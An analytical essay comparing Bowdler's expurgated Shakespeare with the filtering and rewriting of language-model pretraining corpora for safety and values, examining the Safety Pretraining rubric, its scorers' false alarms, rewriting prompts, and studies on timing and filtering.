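# What Sanitized Editions of Literature Show About Rewriting AI Training Text to Teach Values

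## Expurgated books, training text and why the two are compared

Expurgation is the removal or alteration of parts of a text that an editor judges harmful or offensive. It is also called bowdlerizing, after Thomas Bowdler (1754–1825), whose *Family Shakespeare* left out whatever he thought unfit to read aloud at home. Simon Stern gives an example in the First Amendment Encyclopedia. In *Othello*, Iago taunts a man by saying that his daughter and the Moor are "making the beast with two backs", which Bowdler changed to "are now together". Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now edit text in a related way before a model learns from it. They delete parts and have other models reword some of the rest, sometimes to make the prose clearer and sometimes to teach the new model better conduct.

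The American Library Association (ALA) defines expurgation broadly. Its *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights* includes any "deletion, excision, alteration, editing, or obliteration" of part of a book by a library or a body acting for it. ALA's *Censorship by Altering Library Resources* (1973, last amended in 2025) lists glued pages, wording changed without the creator's approval, and commentary in the margins among its examples. Including marginal commentary is surprising, since it leaves every original word in place.

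Expurgation occurs mainly in three settings, which differ in how easily readers can discover the changes. When publishers edit classics for families and schools, the full text usually exists in another edition, so readers can compare the two. Textbooks are harder to check because a compiler selects, shortens and retells material from many sources that pupils seldom see. In translations made under censorship, the translator or an official drops or softens passages, and most readers do not know the original language well enough to notice.

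### How a language model learns from text

A language model starts by learning to predict text. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining, and the texts the model trains on are called the corpus. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the line "Mary had a little lamb" as an example. Given only "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to the words that might follow. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that "had" becomes more probable after "Mary". It then does the same for "Mary had", and so on through the corpus. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even research models that are small by commercial standards may train on hundreds of billions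 of tokens.

Nobody tells the model at this stage which sentences are true or admirable. It learns from the words and their order, so changing the words changes what it learns. Training on Shakespeare's version of Iago's line makes "the beast with two backs" a little more probable at that point, while training on Bowdler's version favours "together".

CSET points out that a model fresh from pretraining produces text that mirrors the internet, including its hate speech and dangerous information. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on feedback, a stage called post-training. Most attempts to give models good values have happened at this stage. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too late, and that values may end up as a thin layer over habits already formed.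 They added short first-person moral reflections to about a tenth of the documents in a corpus, either throughout pretraining or only near its end. The larger of their early-start models did better than its late-start counterpart by 19 percentage points on moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. The late start worked as well or better for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying with harmful requests. The case for starting early therefore looks stronger for values than for refusals, though the evidence here comes from adding text while leaving the original documents intact.

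Training text about AI also seems to affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Extra documents about good behaviour cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

### Why developers filter or rewrite a corpus

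Filtering, which means leaving whole documents or passages out of the corpus, is routine. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information among the material that the company removes. Filtering can also target a particular kind of knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They used a classifier to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed every document that scored above a threshold. A stricter threshold removes more of the dangerous material but also starts to remove ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell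 from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance, with no significant loss on the other tests.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a more durable result. Its filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on text related to biological threats. When other teams filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, however, their models sometimes became easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for removing knowledge than for changing propensities. A model can't learn a precise scientific fact without the small set of documents that contain it. But it can be rude or go along with a bad request without such precise knowledge, and it may even have to learn what bad conduct looks like in order to avoid it. This is a conjecture, though it fits the results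 so far. If it is right, a developer who wants to shape conduct needs something other than deletion.

That is one motive for rewriting for values, which means having a model reword training text so that the trained model learns safer or better conduct from it. Another is to keep the useful information in unsafe pages. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, object that deleting such pages loses this information along with the harm, and their pipeline instead has a model reword the pages with explanations and warnings. However, *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a blog post that proposed filtering and revising a corpus by chosen principles but did not train a model to test the idea, concedes that a model whose corpus contains no deceptive language might become worse at detecting deception.

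Rewriting for quality has no moral aim. A developer has a model reword training text to make it clearer or more useful, often because good web pages are running short. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes one version, in which the model is told to write clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) released 486 billion rephrased tokens, and their paper, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, cites an earlier project that rephrased two trillion. Their comparisons suggest that rewriting helps when it turns a page into a different kind of document, rather than when it only tidies the prose. Models trained partly on web pages recast as mathematical word problems averaged 15.31 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 13.77 for the best ordinary web corpus and 13.14 for Wikipedia-style paraphrase.

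The two kinds of rewriting differ in purpose, but the purpose may not show in the result. A rewrite for quality can flatten an angry essay into a calm list of points even if nobody meant to censor it. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), by contrast, rewrites real scientific papers as prose that bears on decisions, with the aim of giving models a concern for the welfare of people, the biosphere and AI systems. As its title suggests, it teaches facts without preaching, so a reader might well mistake one of its documents for a rewrite for quality.

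### Four kinds of change

Sorting by what happens to the words is therefore more reliable than sorting by motive.

*Cutting* removes text without replacing it. An editor might drop a scene from a book, or a developer might drop a document from the training text, which is also called filtering. Cuts can also be small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, describes automated tools that removed sexual content from the corpus and deleted sensitive personal details from the text.

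*Replacing words* means swapping the offending part of a sentence for something milder, as Bowdler did with Iago's lines. The new sentence still reads smoothly, so the change is hard to see without the original.

*Retelling with a lesson* keeps a text's subject but replaces the way it was told. In one example from Maini and colleagues, the caption of a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) covers a more drastic form, in which the most harmful documents become short dialogues where one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses it.

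*Inventing* adds content that the source never had. It can be deliberate, as when an editor writes a new ending, but language models often do it by accident. ReWire, a method for improving low-quality web pages, lets the rewriting model use its own knowledge and change what the page contains. *Recycling the Web* (2025), which introduced ReWire, acknowledges that the resulting corpus may contain more hallucinations, meaning fluent false statements.

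A single rewrite can involve all of these, though some newer methods involve none. Minder and colleagues group existing work on corpora into removing, rewriting, tagging and adding. Their own method adds reflections to documents and leaves the original text unchanged. The ALA's standard for library books counts notes in the margin as alterations, so it would count these additions too.

### What the comparison can test

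Bowdler and the builder of a training corpus both decide what counts as harm, alter a text accordingly, and pass the result to a reader or a model that will learn from it. For two centuries, people have compared expurgated books with the originals and argued over what was lost. Machine learning researchers can also run a controlled experiment, which nobody could do by raising one generation of schoolchildren on Bowdler and a matched one on Shakespeare. Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus, with the same number of examples in each.

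Still, a model is not a child with a book, and the analogy could fail in at least four places.

The effect of rewriting a text may depend on whether the original survives elsewhere in the corpus. A household that owned only the expurgated edition did not have the missing lines. A corpus from the web may hold many copies of a famous play, along with essays that quote those lines, so rewriting one copy may change very little. An obscure page may appear only once. Developers' practices can make originals more or less likely to survive. OpenAI removes duplicates, which leaves fewer spare copies, whereas Niklaus and colleagues by default trained on an even mixture of rewritten and original text. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that precise knowledge depends on a small number of documents, rewriting should threaten rare facts much more than common attitudes.

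Expurgated books and rewritten training documents also differ in how they use the author's name. An expurgated Shakespeare was sold as Shakespeare, and a buyer could reasonably take the words for his. Nobody sells a rewritten training document under its author's name, so the author's complaint loses some of its force. But ReWire's prompt, one of those that Niklaus and colleagues tested, has the rewriting model write in the original author's voice. If the author's name stays attached to such a text, the trained model may later credit that person with words they never wrote. One safeguard is provenance, the record of where a text came from, who wrote it, when, and what has been done to it since. The *Teach reality, not ethics* corpus has a published list of which model wrote each document. The list helps people who inspect the corpus, but it helps the trained model only if the same information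 also appears in the text that the model learns to predict.

The ALA defends library users' "right to experience works in their original form", but it is not clear that a model has any such right. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the moral status of Anthropic's model deeply uncertain. They write that they "care about being honest with Claude", but weigh this against the need to test it in artificial scenarios. How far such honesty should extend to training text is an open question. The people who use the model have a firmer claim to honesty. If someone asks what a novel or a speech contains, an answer based on a softened version misleads them, whether or not anyone has wronged the model. Users may also have a claim to know which values developers tried to instil. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) observes that techniques for instilling good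 values will instil bad ones too, and calls for developers to disclose what they do to pretraining data and to let many parties help decide which values to encode. Researchers can measure whether rewriting makes models' answers less true.

Finally, a reader who suspects a cut can look for another edition, but a model in training has no way to look up the original. Nor can it check afterwards from memory if OpenAI is right that models keep no copies of their training data, although the company also removes duplicates to lower the risk that a model repeats passages, so models evidently retain some wording. After training, a user or a search tool can supply the original. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it was included in the prompt, but they were studying deletion. A model trained on a rewrite has learned a different version,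 and it might treat the original as the faulty one.

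## How a model is told to rewrite a corpus

A web-sized corpus is too large to edit by hand, so a developer who wants to change one has to write instructions for a model. Maini and colleagues printed most of theirs, and we can read them much like an editor's notes on a manuscript. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages selected for educational value. Automatic scorers rated each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and pages rated 0 stayed unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, rewrote pages rated 1 to 3, keeping the subject but adding warnings and explanations. This is called recontextualization. Pages rated 4 and 5 became refusal dialogues and moral lessons.

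### What counts as unsafe

The scores come from a written rubric, which the table below condenses.

| Score | Examples of what earns it | What happens to the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for any audience, children included | Stays unchanged |
| 1 | "Damn" or "hell", slang, references to alcohol, mild romance | Rewriting |
| 2 | Minor insults, sarcasm, mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer, brief and indirect mentions of politics or religion | Rewriting |
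| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | Rewriting |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activities | Refusal dialogue and moral lesson |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, private information published without consent | Refusal dialogue and moral lesson |

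This threshold is much lower than the word "unsafe" suggests. If a scorer applied the rubric literally, a passing reference to someone's religious beliefs would be enough for a 2, which would include most biographies and much history. Alcohol and mild romance would add most novels. The instructions tell the scorer to consider context and tone, but they make no exception for quotation, history or fiction. Iago's line about the beast with two backs would presumably score a 3. Bowdler's edition of *Othello* would not score a 0 either, because it still includes a murder.

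The rubric's only worked example gives a score of 4, for "illegal activity", to the political opinion that "we should overthrow the government because they are all corrupt". The American Declaration of Independence might score no better, because it affirms a people's right to abolish its government.

Each scorer assigns the highest severity score that any part of the rubric supports. One of the two scorers reads a long page in chunks and gives the whole page the score of its worst chunk. The pipeline then keeps the higher of the two scorers' results. One rough paragraph can therefore set the score for a long, otherwise harmless page, and the model rewrites the whole page, not just that paragraph.

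### The scorers and their false alarms

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score a sample of pages with the rubric, and they treated its scores as the correct answers. For the full corpus they used two cheaper scorers. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a small language model from Alibaba, prompted with the same rubric. The other combined gte-base, an embedding model that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, with a small added layer trained to predict the safety score from those numbers.

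Keeping the higher score suits a developer whose main concern is missing harmful text. Together, the scorers flagged about 95% of the held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated 1 or higher, while a profanity checker of the kind used on an earlier corpus flagged 3% of them.

The combined scorer raised many false alarms. In the first version of their paper, Maini and colleagues published counts for 3,001 held-out pages, of which GPT-4o-mini had rated 2,548 as 0, or entirely safe. The combined scorer gave 671 of those, or 26%, a score of at least 1. It put 833 pages in the range for rewriting, and 600 of them were pages GPT-4o-mini had rated 0. The combined counts do not fully agree with the separate counts for each scorer, but Qwen's separate counts support the same conclusion, since 612 of the 954 pages it scored from 1 to 3 were ones GPT-4o-mini had rated 0. GPT-4o-mini is also a model and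 may have scored some of these pages too low, but most of the pages sent for rewriting still seem not to have needed it.

Mistakenly flagging a harmless page also does more harm in rewriting than in filtering. If a filter removes the page, other pages on the same subject may make up for the loss, but rewriting replaces it with a version that carries an unnecessary warning.

The models made some bad errors in the trial stage. Llama 3.1 3B gave a score of 3 to a page of rainfall forecasts for the Comox Valley in Canada, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity". Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing "illegal activity". Both models are smaller than the language models in the final pipeline, so these errors are weak evidence of how often the final scorers made serious mistakes.

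In the third example, an article about a student's motorized sunglasses opened with a joke about the sun, mentioning the Earth ending in a ball of fire and a "massive glowing ball" in the sky. Llama 3.1 8B missed the joke and scored the article 4, for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure. Maini and colleagues found that the Llama models often gave 4s and 5s to pages that human reviewers rated 0, so they left those models out of the final scorer. But they kept Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter, which had to decide which ideas in a page were harmful and how to rephrase them.

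### From summaries to a teacher's script

The rewriting instructions went through several drafts. The first, tried on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, asked for a summary of the main points "avoiding explicit details", with a preamble describing the summary as a high-level overview of a challenging topic. Maini and colleagues judged the results "overly sanitized" because they often skipped critical details, which is unsurprising given the prompt. A second draft asked for a rephrasing that opened with a disclaimer. Its output gave better context but was sometimes too wordy and still left out key points.

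Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best. The new prompt described the pupils as young, with "malleable minds", and told the model, "Don't eliminate any of the ideas". It also included the statement that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing". Maini and colleagues report that this version preserved more factual information, though they give no figures.

They also used GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, to write example answers and suggest improvements to the prompt. One of their standard questions told it that the response was missing key information and asked how to limit omissions. So they knew that omission was the method's main weakness and worked on it, but they had no way to tell how much of it remained.

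The teacher's prompt was also less strict than it sounds. Along with the instruction to keep every idea, it included one to "use your discretion to filter out any such harmful content", which left the model to decide what to remove.

### Demands that pull against each other

The appendix prints seven templates, although the paper's introduction mentions twelve. The seven are for a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a conversation between parent and child, a conversation between two friends, and a YouTube Kids video. A program picks one at random for each page, whereas a human editor would presumably choose the form to suit the subject. The rewritten caption of a postcard showing a lynching in Duluth matches the parent-and-child template, but the program could as easily have picked the YouTube Kids template, which suggests "simple analogies or gentle humor".

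All seven templates require the model to keep the core ideas of the page, make them suitable for middle school pupils (roughly ages 11 to 13), and explain why anything sensitive is sensitive. Nearly all also require every sentence or line to be safe even when read alone, and five prescribe a reassuring or constructive ending. A model often can't satisfy all of these requirements at once, even though each sounds reasonable.

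The prompt requires the model to keep all core ideas while removing or rephrasing anything "harmful, traumatic, or propaganda-like". These demands are compatible when the harm lies in the wording, as in a recipe full of swearing, but they conflict on a page that explains what wartime propaganda claimed, because the claims are the core ideas. The model has to remove the claims, make them vague, or keep them and break the rule against propaganda-like text. The prompt doesn't specify which demand takes priority.

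The rule that each sentence must be safe by itself probably changes texts the most, because so many sentences depend on their context. A historian quotes a slogan in one sentence and criticizes it in the next. A satirist writes the opposite of what he means. Novelists give villains lines that nobody should take as advice. In a play like Othello, the rule would change most of what Iago says. The rule may have a practical purpose, since a model can reproduce a sentence without the warning that came with it. But it is hard to reconcile with the demand for a warning before or after each sensitive idea, because a sentence that is safe by itself doesn't need one. A rewriter can obey both rules only by making the sentence harmless and then adding a warning anyway.

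Writing for twelve-year-olds can also leave out useful details. A page that scores 2 because it gives medical or tax advice without a disclaimer was probably written for adults, who may need the dose or the deadline. An explanation for children could easily omit these, and the templates include no specific instruction to keep them. Bowdler edited for families, but the users of a language model include doctors, lawyers and historians. A developer who wants a model to behave well with them has no obvious reason to teach it everything at a middle-school level.

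A page about an unsolved murder may contain no uplifting message, so the rewriting model has to invent one for the ending. One such ending does little harm, but many of them could teach the model trained on the corpus that accounts of terrible events normally end with a lesson and some encouragement.

Finally, every template begins with a statement that the topic is sensitive, which is true only if the scorers were right. If a page of rainfall forecasts reached the rewriter by mistake, the model would be instructed to treat it as "a very sensitive topic" and would have no option to return it unchanged. It might still summarize the forecasts plainly, or it might find something in them to warn about because it was instructed to look. Most of the pages in the rewriting range may have been harmless, so this conflict could matter more than any of the others.

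### Refusals and moral lessons

The rewritten text forms a dataset called SafeWeb, with more than 100 billion tokens. Pages scored 4 or 5 went into two other datasets, RefuseWeb and Moral Education, whose documents keep far less of the source.

For RefuseWeb, a model turned each page into a dialogue in which a user makes a request containing "problematic elements from the original text". The assistant politely declines, explains why the request is harmful and, where appropriate, offers an alternative. A program then replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, such as student and teacher, to vary the dialogues.

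Many harmful pages are not requests, so the model has to invent one. For example, the rubric's sentence about overthrowing a corrupt government expresses an opinion, which in RefuseWeb would have to become a request for help that somebody refuses. Harmless pages can end up in RefuseWeb too. Among the held-out pages that the gte-base scorer rated 4 or 5, about a fifth (20 pages) had a 0 from GPT-4o-mini. Because the higher score counts, a lower score from Qwen could not change those ratings.

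For Moral Education, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the refusal dialogues as short third-person articles, keeping the "core ethical message" of the refusal. It was given only the dialogues, not the original pages they were based on. Maini and colleagues describe the aim as reducing harm while "retaining informative value", but neither prompt includes an instruction to keep any facts. The topic can survive, and perhaps a sense of what was wrong with the page. That may be all anyone would want to keep from a page of threats, but a page that scored 4 for its account of a conspiracy theory could have contained names, dates and claims that a historian would want.

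The prompt also calls for articles that "could naturally appear" on educational websites or ethics blogs. The text therefore gives the model trained on it no sign that another model wrote it.

### Did anyone compare the rewrites with the originals?

Maini and colleagues say that their method preserves "essential factual information", but they did not measure its faithfulness, meaning how far a rewrite keeps what its source says without omission, contradiction or invention.

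Maini and colleagues listed harmful phrases in 14 categories and found that they appeared much less often after rewriting. But the self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", the hate list includes "hate speech", and the elections list includes "voter suppression". By this count, a rewrite would look safer if it dropped the hotline from a page about depression or left the suppression of Black voters out of a history of the American South. Maini and colleagues do note that the count should not fall to zero, because an explanation of a sensitive topic has to mention it.

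Their other evidence comes from general benchmarks. Models trained on the original web pages averaged 42.8% across nine tests, and models trained on safe pages plus rewrites averaged 43.5%. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the score fell from 35.2% with the original pages to 33.0% with the rewrites. The drop is consistent with rewriting losing facts, but a two-point difference with no error estimate is weak evidence. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a later paper by five of the same researchers, reports a more favourable result using the same three datasets. Models that received the rewrites and refusals from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 6.0% for models trained only on safe pages. This suggests that a rewritten page may be better than no page, but it doesn't show whether the rewrite is as good as the original.

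A benchmark average can't settle that, because no benchmark tests most of the facts at risk. Comparing a few hundred rewrites with their sources would have been more informative. Developers who rewrite for quality have taken the problem more seriously. The paraphrasing prompt in *KItCAT* (2026), a paper on teaching models new knowledge, forbids adding, removing or altering facts. It requires the paraphrase to preserve names, dates, numbers and direct quotations, and to include the title, author or publication if the source text mentions them. None of the seven safety templates mentions any of these. A model may not follow such instructions, but *RePro* (2025) shows that checking is practical. It rewards a rewriting model for faithfulness during training, and it found that other rewriters added material that was not in their sources.

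### A published rule and a private judgment

Readers had to infer Bowdler's standard by comparing his edition with a full one, but anyone can read the pipeline's rubric. A critic can point to its line about political and religious beliefs and argue for removing it. Changing that line would change how the pipeline treats every page the line affects, whereas persuading one editor would not change how other editors work.

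The rewrites and a safety classifier are public, but the classifier that Maini and colleagues released uses gte-large, a bigger embedding model than the one in their pipeline. It scored only 109 of the 2,548 safe held-out pages above 0, compared with 191 for gte-base and 621 for Qwen. Readers cannot use it alone to work out which pages were sent for rewriting. On the project's website, Maini and colleagues describe all their code, data and models as open source, but the entries for the trained models and training code read "Stay Tuned!"

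The rewriting is also less consistent than it seems. The same rubric applies to every page, but the template is chosen at random and Llama 3.1 8B makes the important choices. In that respect, the pipeline still relies on private judgment, now a model's instead of an editor's, and the model doesn't record what it removes or why.

An editor who expurgates a play has at least read it, but one person would need around 2,500 years of full-time reading to get through SafeWeb's 100 billion tokens, or about 75 billion words. Maini and colleagues report that they manually reviewed examples before writing the prompts, compared some human scores with the models' scores, and used a sample of 128 pages to refine the scoring. They call the classifier's 10,000 training examples "expert-annotated" in one place and "GPT-4 labeled" in another. With so little human reading, a mistake in the rule can spread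 to every page of a certain kind before anyone notices, while an editor's lapse usually spoils a passage or a book.

People can review more of a model's output while choosing and instructing it, which is when their review helps most. Minder and colleagues had people review sample outputs at this stage for the model that would write the moral reflections. They used the same family of safety scores on about 500 million documents. They treated only scores of 3 and above as harmful, which covered 5.5% of the tokens, and deliberately added reflections to an equal amount of harmless text. Because they left the documents themselves intact, a false alarm only added an unnecessary comment, averaging 53 tokens, and would not have removed the rainfall forecast.

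## Cutting passages out

Henrietta Bowdler made the cuts for the first edition of *The Family Shakespeare*, which appeared in 1807 with twenty plays and no editor's name. According to Yarn's *The sanitized Shakespeare of Mary Lamb and Henrietta Bowdler*, a publisher in Bath printed a small run, and the book became popular only after Henrietta's brother Thomas persuaded a London firm to publish a larger edition under his own name. That edition appeared in 1818, with 36 plays in ten volumes.

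Both editors said they had only made cuts. Henrietta claimed in her preface that she had not added a single line, according to Golda Meir Library's *The Family Shakespeare*, a catalogue page that still credits the book to Thomas. She had tried to remove whatever could give "just offence to the religious and virtuous mind". Thomas wrote on his title page that "nothing is added to the original text". They were imitating their father, who had left out the immodest parts when he read Shakespeare aloud at home.

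The claim was not quite true. The first edition cut about a tenth of the text, but it also sometimes changed "God!" to "Heavens!", according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bowdlers Wanted to Clean Up Shakespeare*. Henrietta also cut passages simply because they bored her, including some of the clown Touchstone's verses in *As You Like It*. Thomas restored several scenes she had cut but removed more of the sexual and religious allusions, according to Senate House Library's *The Family Shakespeare*.

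### What the cuts do to the plays

*A Critical and Historical Analysis of Charles and Mary Lamb's Tales* (Skinner, 2011) compares Thomas's versions of several speeches with the edition he worked from. Iago's taunt about the beast with two backs comes from the first scene of *Othello*, where he stands at night under the window of Brabantio, a senator. He wants Brabantio to be furious that his daughter has gone off with Othello, the Moor, so he also shouts that "an old black ram" is "tupping your white ewe". Thomas cut the ram and the ewe, along with a later line about a "Barbary horse". In his version, Iago says that Brabantio has been robbed and should wake the neighbours. Brabantio still learns that his daughter is with Othello, but the cuts remove Iago's racism and his way of manipulating people, which is to find the image his victim can least bear. Thomas also changed Brabantio's reply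 from "What profane wretch art thou?" to "What wretch art thou?", presumably because Iago no longer says anything profane.

A cut in the fourth act weakens Othello's motive for murder. Iago is pretending that Cassio, Othello's lieutenant, has confessed to sleeping with Othello's wife. He says "lie" and stops. Othello asks, "With her?", and Iago answers, "With her, on her; what you will." Othello repeats the words in horror and begins to rave. Thomas removed this exchange, so his Othello asks what Cassio did, hears that Iago doesn't know, and starts raving at once. He still says, "It is not the words that shake me thus", although Iago has now said very little. Without the skilful lie that Shakespeare gave Iago, Othello seems to need only a hint.

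The porter in *Macbeth* shows how a cut can leave behind a line that no longer makes sense. Woken by knocking after a night of drinking, he pretends to be the gatekeeper of hell and welcomes a series of sinners. He advises one to bring plenty of napkins, because "here you'll sweat for't". Thomas cut hell and the sinners but kept the napkins, so his porter tells an unknown visitor to have "napkins enough about you" for no reason. Skinner argues that the story stays coherent without the missing jokes, and the plot does, but Thomas's readers lose an irony. Macbeth has just murdered the king in this castle, so the porter's joke about hell is closer to the truth than he realizes.

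Thomas made a much larger cut in *Henry IV, Part 2*, removing the prostitute Doll Tearsheet and, with her, a whole tavern scene. It is the only scene in that play where Prince Hal and his old drinking companion Falstaff meet before Hal becomes king and disowns him. Without it, Hal rejects a friend he has not met earlier in the play. In *Part 1*, Thomas also cut Hal's joke that civil war will let men buy "maidenheads" by the hundred, like hobnails. Skinner points out that a better-behaved Hal has less to grow out of, which makes his reform less impressive.

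Some offensive material was too central to cut. The plot of *Othello* depends on a false accusation of adultery, so Thomas kept the accusation and defended the play in a preface as a warning against jealousy. He advised readers who still objected to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet", meaning that they should read it privately. In *Measure for Measure*, a judge offers to spare a man's life if the man's sister will sleep with him. Thomas could not make the play fit for family reading, so he reprinted a version by the actor John Philip Kemble instead.

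Rosa Baughan thought the Bowdlers had been too cautious. Her *Shakespeare's Plays Abridged and Revised for the Use of Girls* came out in two volumes, in 1863 and 1871. She had first planned a book of extracts, but decided that a fine line loses much of its charm when readers don't know which character is speaking. She cut comedy most, because it had the freest language and she expected girls to appreciate it least. Yarn reports that *Hamlet* takes up fifteen pages and *Romeo and Juliet* nine. The full *Hamlet* is about 30,000 words long. Fifteen pages might hold the murders and the best-known speeches, but hardly the hesitation and changes of mind that make up most of Hamlet's character.

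### Readers who might have had no Shakespeare

The best argument for these editions is that they gave Shakespeare to people who would not otherwise have read him. Young women in particular often depended on a father, brother or teacher to decide what was suitable. In a review from the early 1820s, which appears in First Things' *Bowdlerized Shakespeare*, the critic Francis Jeffrey described the embarrassment of a man who comes across an indecent line while reading to his family and can't think of a substitute in time. Jeffrey was grateful to Thomas Bowdler for preventing such scenes. Families evidently found Bowdler's book useful, since it had gone through about fifty editions by 1900.

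We cannot tell from those sales what the buyers would have read instead. Some parents would have skipped passages themselves, as the Bowdlers' father did, and later in the century a working-class reader could buy a complete Shakespeare for a shilling. Not all women wanted protection, either. When the men in Emily Dickinson's Shakespeare club offered to mark the questionable passages in everyone's copies, the women said they would read everything. The argument is therefore strongest for girls whose families would have kept the full text from them, and it is hard to know how many there were.

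Jeffrey wanted the indecent lines removed from every edition, not just from one for families. He thought they "ought not to have been written" and "should now cease to be printed". That would have undermined the argument from access, because a girl who enjoyed the cut version could never have gone on to read the full one. A developer who filters a page out of a corpus does something close to what Jeffrey wanted, at least for the model trained on that corpus, unless another copy of the page gets past the filter.

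### A model trained only on safe pages

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* includes a test of such a model. Dylan Sam and four colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They used the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral lessons from Maini and colleagues' pipeline, but varied when they introduced them. One model had them from the start, while others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens. The last model trained only on safe pages throughout, as it would if a developer had filtered out everything else.

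| Safety material begins | TriviaQA (recall of facts) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 12.7% | 7.4% | 37.2% |
| After 20% of training | 10.0% | 6.1% | 36.7% |
| After 60% of training | 5.8% | 5.5% | 35.6% |
| Never (safe pages only) | 6.0% | 4.9% | 36.1% |

To measure safety before any post-training, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a harmful text and checked whether the model continued it harmfully. They used standard decoding, which here meant drawing each new token at random from the model's ten most probable candidates. The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four, and the models that received the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. Those two also did better than the safe-only model after post-training. The gaps were clearest after benign finetuning on school mathematics,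 when the 20% model was the most robust.

The best starting point changed when the researchers used a different decoding method. They had scattered a special warning tag through harmful pages so that models would learn to associate the tag with harm. A program called SafeBeam then generated several continuations at once and dropped those after which the model gave the tag a high probability. With SafeBeam, the safest model was generally the one that had received the tagged pages and other safety material from the start, and so had the most practice at telling harmful text from harmless text. However, the 20% and 60% models were better at resisting attacks that used strings of characters optimized to make them comply.

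The model trained only on safe pages did poorly, presumably because its training text had few examples of anyone recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that a model may need examples of bad conduct to learn to avoid it. Bowdler similarly kept the jealousy in *Othello* as a warning.

That explanation also weakens the comparison. The other three models had read many refusals, so the safe-only model may have done worse because it hadn't, even if filtering itself did no harm. None of the four models trained on the unfiltered corpus, so the study doesn't show whether filtering is worse than doing nothing. However, in an ablation by Maini and colleagues, which tested their method with parts left out, safe-only data did raise the attack success rate.

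Timing is also hard to separate from quantity, because a model that started on the safety material earlier was also trained on more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer. That is a fair answer for the safety results but not for TriviaQA, where the two models trained on the most safety material scored clearly higher than the other two.

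The TriviaQA scores also make it less certain that rewriting restores the facts that filtering removes. The model that started at 60% had rewritten pages in its training mix for the last 240 billion tokens, yet it scored no better than the model that never saw any. Perhaps facts must recur over a longer period before a small model retains them. Or the models that started earlier may have gained from something else in the synthetic text, such as its high quality, which the researchers credit for the better scores. The published scores have no error margins, so chance could explain some of the differences.

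Finally, "safe" was probably a very strict standard. If it meant a score of 0 on Maini and colleagues' rubric, their scorers would have rejected more than a third of the held-out pages described earlier. A corpus filtered that heavily is closer to Baughan's *Hamlet* than to Bowdler's. The result may not apply to a developer who removes only a few percent of pages, or to commercial models, which are far larger and train on far more text.

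### Whose writing a filter removes

Thomas Bowdler noticed that indecent expressions in *Othello* "abound in the speeches of the inferior characters". His cuts could therefore affect characters of low rank most. In the examples above, a porter loses most of his speech and a prostitute is removed entirely. Filters for AI training text can also affect some groups more than others.

The classic case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from a 2019 crawl of the web. They discarded any page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without this rule. The list includes "sex", so the rule would have removed a page containing the whole of *Julius Caesar*, because Portia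 asks her husband whether he thinks her "no stronger than my sex".

Such a rule is more likely to remove long pages because they have more chances to include a listed word. By Dodge and colleagues' counts, the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the discarded pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained. Only 31% of a sample of discarded pages fell into groups with largely sexual content. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

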